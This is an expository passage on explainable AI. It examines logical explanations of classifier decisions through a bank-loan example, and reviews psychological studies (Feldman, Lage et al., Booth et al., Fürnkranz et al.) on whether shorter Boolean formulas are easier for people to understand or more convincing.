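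The size of the difference is partly due to the test. Koriche and colleagues measured errors on uniformly random inputs after splitting numerical features into three bins. If each bin is a separate yes-or-no feature, only three in eight random inputs place a given numerical feature in exactly one bin. With ten numerical features, fewer than one random input in 10,000 describes a possible case. They also note that the rules from Anchors sometimes disagreed with the classifier's decision, which raised Anchors' error on several data sets.

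The solver's objective is also flawed. It treats a rule as a classifier that predicts the applicant's decision when the rule holds and the opposite decision otherwise, so it also penalizes mistakes on inputs the rule does not cover. For the applicant (1,1,0), the rules p and p ∧ q are each wrong about one of the eight inputs, (1,0,1) for p and (1,0,0) for p ∧ q. The objective therefore does not favor p ∧ q, although p ∧ q guarantees acceptance and p fails for a quarter of the inputs it covers. Koriche and colleagues point out that their error bound holds on average over applicants, not for each one.

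A more basic weakness of sample-based sufficient reasons is that a new case can refute them. If the bank adds the rejected applicant (1,0,1) to its list, {p} is no longer sufficient, and the applicant (1,1,0) needs a new explanation, {p,q} or {p,r}. New cases cannot refute a contrastive reason. The rejected case (0,1,0) shows that changing the income alone can change the decision, and this remains true whatever cases are added. A larger sample can only show that a smaller change would also have been enough. The bank can therefore reliably say what could have changed a decision, but its explanation of what guaranteed the decision remains provisional until the list contains every possible input.

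## Is a shorter formula simpler for a person?

The definitions in the previous sections assume that the shorter of two correct explanations is better, which logic cannot prove. Bassan and colleagues call it a "well-established principle" that smaller explanations are easier to interpret, and later in the same paper a "common assumption". *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) gives a limit of nine features, above which an explanation is probably too large for people. It cites George Miller's 1956 paper, which is about how many items people can hold in mind, not about explanations. An item can also be a group, so the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

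Another common justification is Occam's razor, which Kuusisto and Janhunen cite as a reason to look for short explanations. Preferring simple formulas helps to avoid overfitting when the formulas are learned from data. This argument does not apply to an explanation that provably guarantees a decision, because such an explanation cannot overfit.

A better argument for short explanations is that they cover more cases. Removing a literal from a conjunction doubles the number of assignments that satisfy it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that, for image classifiers, explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones did. This is a good reason to prefer short explanations, but it doesn't show that people find them simpler.

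"Simpler" could mean that a shorter explanation takes less time to read, that people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, or that they find it more convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, separate the last two. They call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but implausible.

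### Length depends on the language

With only ∧, ∨ and ¬, the shortest way to write "exactly one of p and q" is

(p ∨ q) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q),

which has size 8. Jaakkola and colleagues use the exclusive-or sign ⊕ as an abbreviation for this formula. If ⊕ were a connective of the language, p ⊕ q would have size 3. The difference grows quickly with the number of features. "An odd number of these 16 features are true" has size 31 with ⊕. Without it, the size is at least 512, by a theorem that Valeriy Khrapchenko proved in 1971.

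In *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023) add operators such as "at least three of" to express checklists, like a list of symptoms of which a patient must have a minimum number. "At least three of these five features" has size 6, counting the operator and each feature. As a decision tree, the same rule needs 19 tests, and the CNF they generated for it contains 29 literals.

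Adding two-argument connectives can shorten the explanation of a single decision by at most one symbol. Suppose an explanation contains k feature symbols joined by such connectives. Its size is at least 2k − 1. As with ordinary formulas, the conjunction of the input's literals for these features (or its negation, for a rejection) is also an explanation, and it can be written with size at most 2k. For example, if the classifier is p ⊕ q, the acceptance of (1,0) has the explanation p ∧ ¬q, of size 4. If ⊕ is allowed as a connective, p ⊕ q is also an explanation, of size 3.

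New feature symbols are more dangerous. Let c be true exactly when the classifier accepts. Then c has size 1 and explains every decision, just like a program that calls the bank's own model. Several rules about the language could exclude c:

- Allow only the classifier's input features. This excludes c, but also concepts that might help readers. It also fails if one of the features is itself a score from another model that already settles the decision.
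- Count the definition of each new symbol, like the code that a program calls. For the running example φ = p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r), c then costs 1 + 6 = 7, compared with 3 for p ∧ q. The definition has to count every time. If the bank could pay for it once and then use c in 10,000 letters, c would be the cheapest explanation again.
- Allow a new symbol only if readers can tell whether it is true of a case without consulting the classifier. "Has a bad credit record" might qualify, while c does not.

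The last rule is the closest to what we want, but applying it requires knowing something about the readers.

### Learning concepts from examples

Jaakkola and colleagues cite *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) to support the claim that length measures difficulty. Feldman showed 215 people pictures of "amoebas" that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. A screen displayed all the members of an invented species above all the non-members for a limited time. Participants then saw the amoebas one by one and had to say which belonged to the species. The species covered 41 logical types.

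Feldman measured the complexity of each species by the number of literals in the shortest formula for it. People made more mistakes on species with longer formulas. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested how easily people learn six types of species with three features and four members. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman reported that formula length predicts exactly this order, but he had shortened the formulas with heuristic methods that missed some shorter ones.

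| Type | An object belongs to the species if | Literals according to Feldman | Literals in the shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is false | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b have the same value | 4 | 4 |
| III | c is false and a is false, or c is true and b is false | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at most one feature is true | 6 | 5 |
| V | a is true exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 |
| VI | an even number of features are true | 10 | 10 |

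For type III, for instance, the formula (¬a ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬b ∧ c) is enough to define the category. The psychologist Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that the exact prediction fails with the corrected lengths. Type III should then be as easy as type II and easier than type V, but people found it harder than type II and about as hard as type V. The prediction still holds for the easiest and the hardest type.

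Type VI is also evidence about which language to use. Its formula in a language with ⊕, ¬(a ⊕ b ⊕ c), has only three literals. Types III, IV and V need at least three, because they depend on all three features. Counting literals in that language would therefore give the wrong prediction that type VI is no harder than these. Counting them in formulas with "and", "or" and "not" was the better measure, at least for Feldman's participants.

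Chater's *The logic of human learning* (2000) called the result important but asked how far it extends beyond such concepts. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), with Feldman among them, describe it as a high point of research on the syntax of concepts, which was followed by a second wave of research. A more specific problem for explanations is that Feldman's participants never saw a formula. They had to find the rule themselves, whereas the refused applicant gets the rule from the bank.

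The smaller group's advantage may still matter when explaining refusals. For the rejected applicant (1,0,1), the explanation is the requirement q ∨ ¬r, which three of the four combinations of q and r satisfy. Its negation, the shortcoming ¬q ∧ r, is equally long but describes only one combination, so Feldman's result suggests that people would find the shortcoming easier to grasp.

### Reading and applying rules

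In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave participants a list of if-then rules about which foods an imaginary alien likes in which situations, or which medicines it needs for which symptoms. Participants then had to choose a suitable food or medicine, check a suggested one, or decide whether a change in the situation would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of 367, mainly excluding those who failed practice questions. The table shows their estimates of how much longer a correct answer took.

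| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings. Lines and terms had a significant effect in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either. Formula size doesn't reflect these differences, because it counts the second occurrence of a symbol the same as the first.

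A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "rainy or calm". When the combination had a name, people took 8 seconds longer in the food setting and 13 seconds longer in the medicine setting than when the rules spelled it out each time, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. The names may have made the rules harder to scan. So even a new symbol with its definition included can slow readers down, though a concept they already know well might not.

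None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so they think any difficulty showed up as extra time. But people were less accurate when they had to judge the effect of a change to the input than when they had to choose a food or medicine. In the experiment on length, the questions about input changes also took 14 to 21 seconds longer, while lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten added only 8 to 9 seconds.

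Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, found much the same for logical formulas. They asked 25 people 60 questions each about when an automated agent would act, for example whether a car would speed up, and presented the formulas as indented lists in English. Formula size affected response time and confidence but had no detectable effect on accuracy, which averaged 93%. The formulas were fairly short, though. Booth and colleagues had dropped two kinds that were so long that participants in pilot studies were unwilling to work through them.

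There is some evidence that longer explanations also cause mistakes. Lage and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it harder to reproduce a model's house price predictions accurately when the explanation was longer. But they also mention studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

People say they prefer short explanations. In a user study in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared two explanations of why a scheduling program had chosen certain meeting times. Length was the number of people's preferences an explanation cited. Of those who compared lengths two and three, 64% found the shorter one easier to understand, as did 81% of those who compared lengths two and four. The study analyzed responses from 127 people and used a single scenario. It measured which explanation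 seemed easier to participants but did not test whether they understood it better.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked 390 people which of two rules was more plausible. They used 158 pairs of rules on four topics: traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. In each pair, one rule was longer, but both applied to a similar number of cases. The participants were not experts, so they had to rely on common sense. Their nearly 3,000 judgments showed no general preference for shorter rules, and on two of the four topics they preferred the longer ones.

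One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone because the added detail makes the story fit better. The content of the conditions also matters. In earlier work, people found it plausible that cities which have hosted the Summer Olympics have a high quality of life. They were less convinced by a rule based on the number of music records made in a city and the number of companies there, though it also fitted the data well.

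This is evidence against the claim that shorter explanations are more convincing, but not a good reason to lengthen them. The bank could tell the accepted applicant (1,1,0) that they were accepted because of a steady income, a guarantor and a clean payment record. This might sound more convincing than p ∧ q, and it guarantees acceptance, but it wrongly suggests that all three were needed. Extra detail can also lead to too much trust. According to Lage and colleagues, a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues found that people relied too much on medical software when its explanations were very detailed, and trusted it less when they were short.

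### Normal forms and other measures

Jaakkola and colleagues acknowledge that short expressions can be hard to parse. They suggest requiring a normal form, such as CNF or DNF, in which the meaning of a short formula can be read directly, or letting the complexity measure m depend on the input as well as the formula.

Booth and colleagues tested normal forms directly and found that neither CNF nor DNF had a significant effect on accuracy, time or confidence. With only 25 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a small benefit, and when the researchers later showed people four forms side by side, most picked CNF or DNF as the easiest. But when we explain a whole classifier, requiring a normal form can make the formula much longer. For example, "at least three of five" needs ten terms of three literals each in DNF.

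The shortest explanation of a single decision is already a conjunction or disjunction of literals, except that Jaakkola and colleagues merge its negations to save symbols. In English, a merged formula such as ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c) reads "none of a, b and c". When Booth and colleagues asked which connectives were hard, 23 of their 25 participants named "none of". Formulas with many negated connectives also had a barely significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.046), but the researchers ran many such tests. A normal form helps here because it forbids merged negations. We could also stop counting negations towards a formula's length, so that merging them saves nothing.

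The form of a rule can affect how people use it even when its meaning stays the same. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model both as a DNF and as a scoring system that adds up points. People relied more on the scoring system but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the scoring system look more complicated by using fractional points, people behaved much as they did with the DNF. A form that looks simple can therefore encourage people to trust a model too much.

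A measure that depends on the input can account for how much of a formula the reader has to check. Some of Booth and colleagues' participants liked DNF because they could stop at the first true term. For the applicant (1,1,0), a reader of (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬r) can stop after p and q. But if m counted only the literals this reader checks, the whole DNF would get the same value as p ∧ q, and the shorter explanation would no longer score as simpler. So m also has to count the parts the reader can skip.

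Neither remedy addresses differences between features. In Booth and colleagues' study, the subject matter affected accuracy, time and confidence. Checking whether "pulse is not between 40 and 70" takes more work than checking whether there is a car on the left. A measure could weight each feature by how long readers take to check it or how often they get it wrong. The weights would have to come from experiments with the intended readers, since m can depend on the applicant's data but not on who reads the letter. The theory would need little change. If m adds up the weights of the feature symbols in a formula and ignores negations and connectives, the best explanation of an acceptance can still be a conjunction of the applicant's own literals, because such a conjunction mentions each feature only once.
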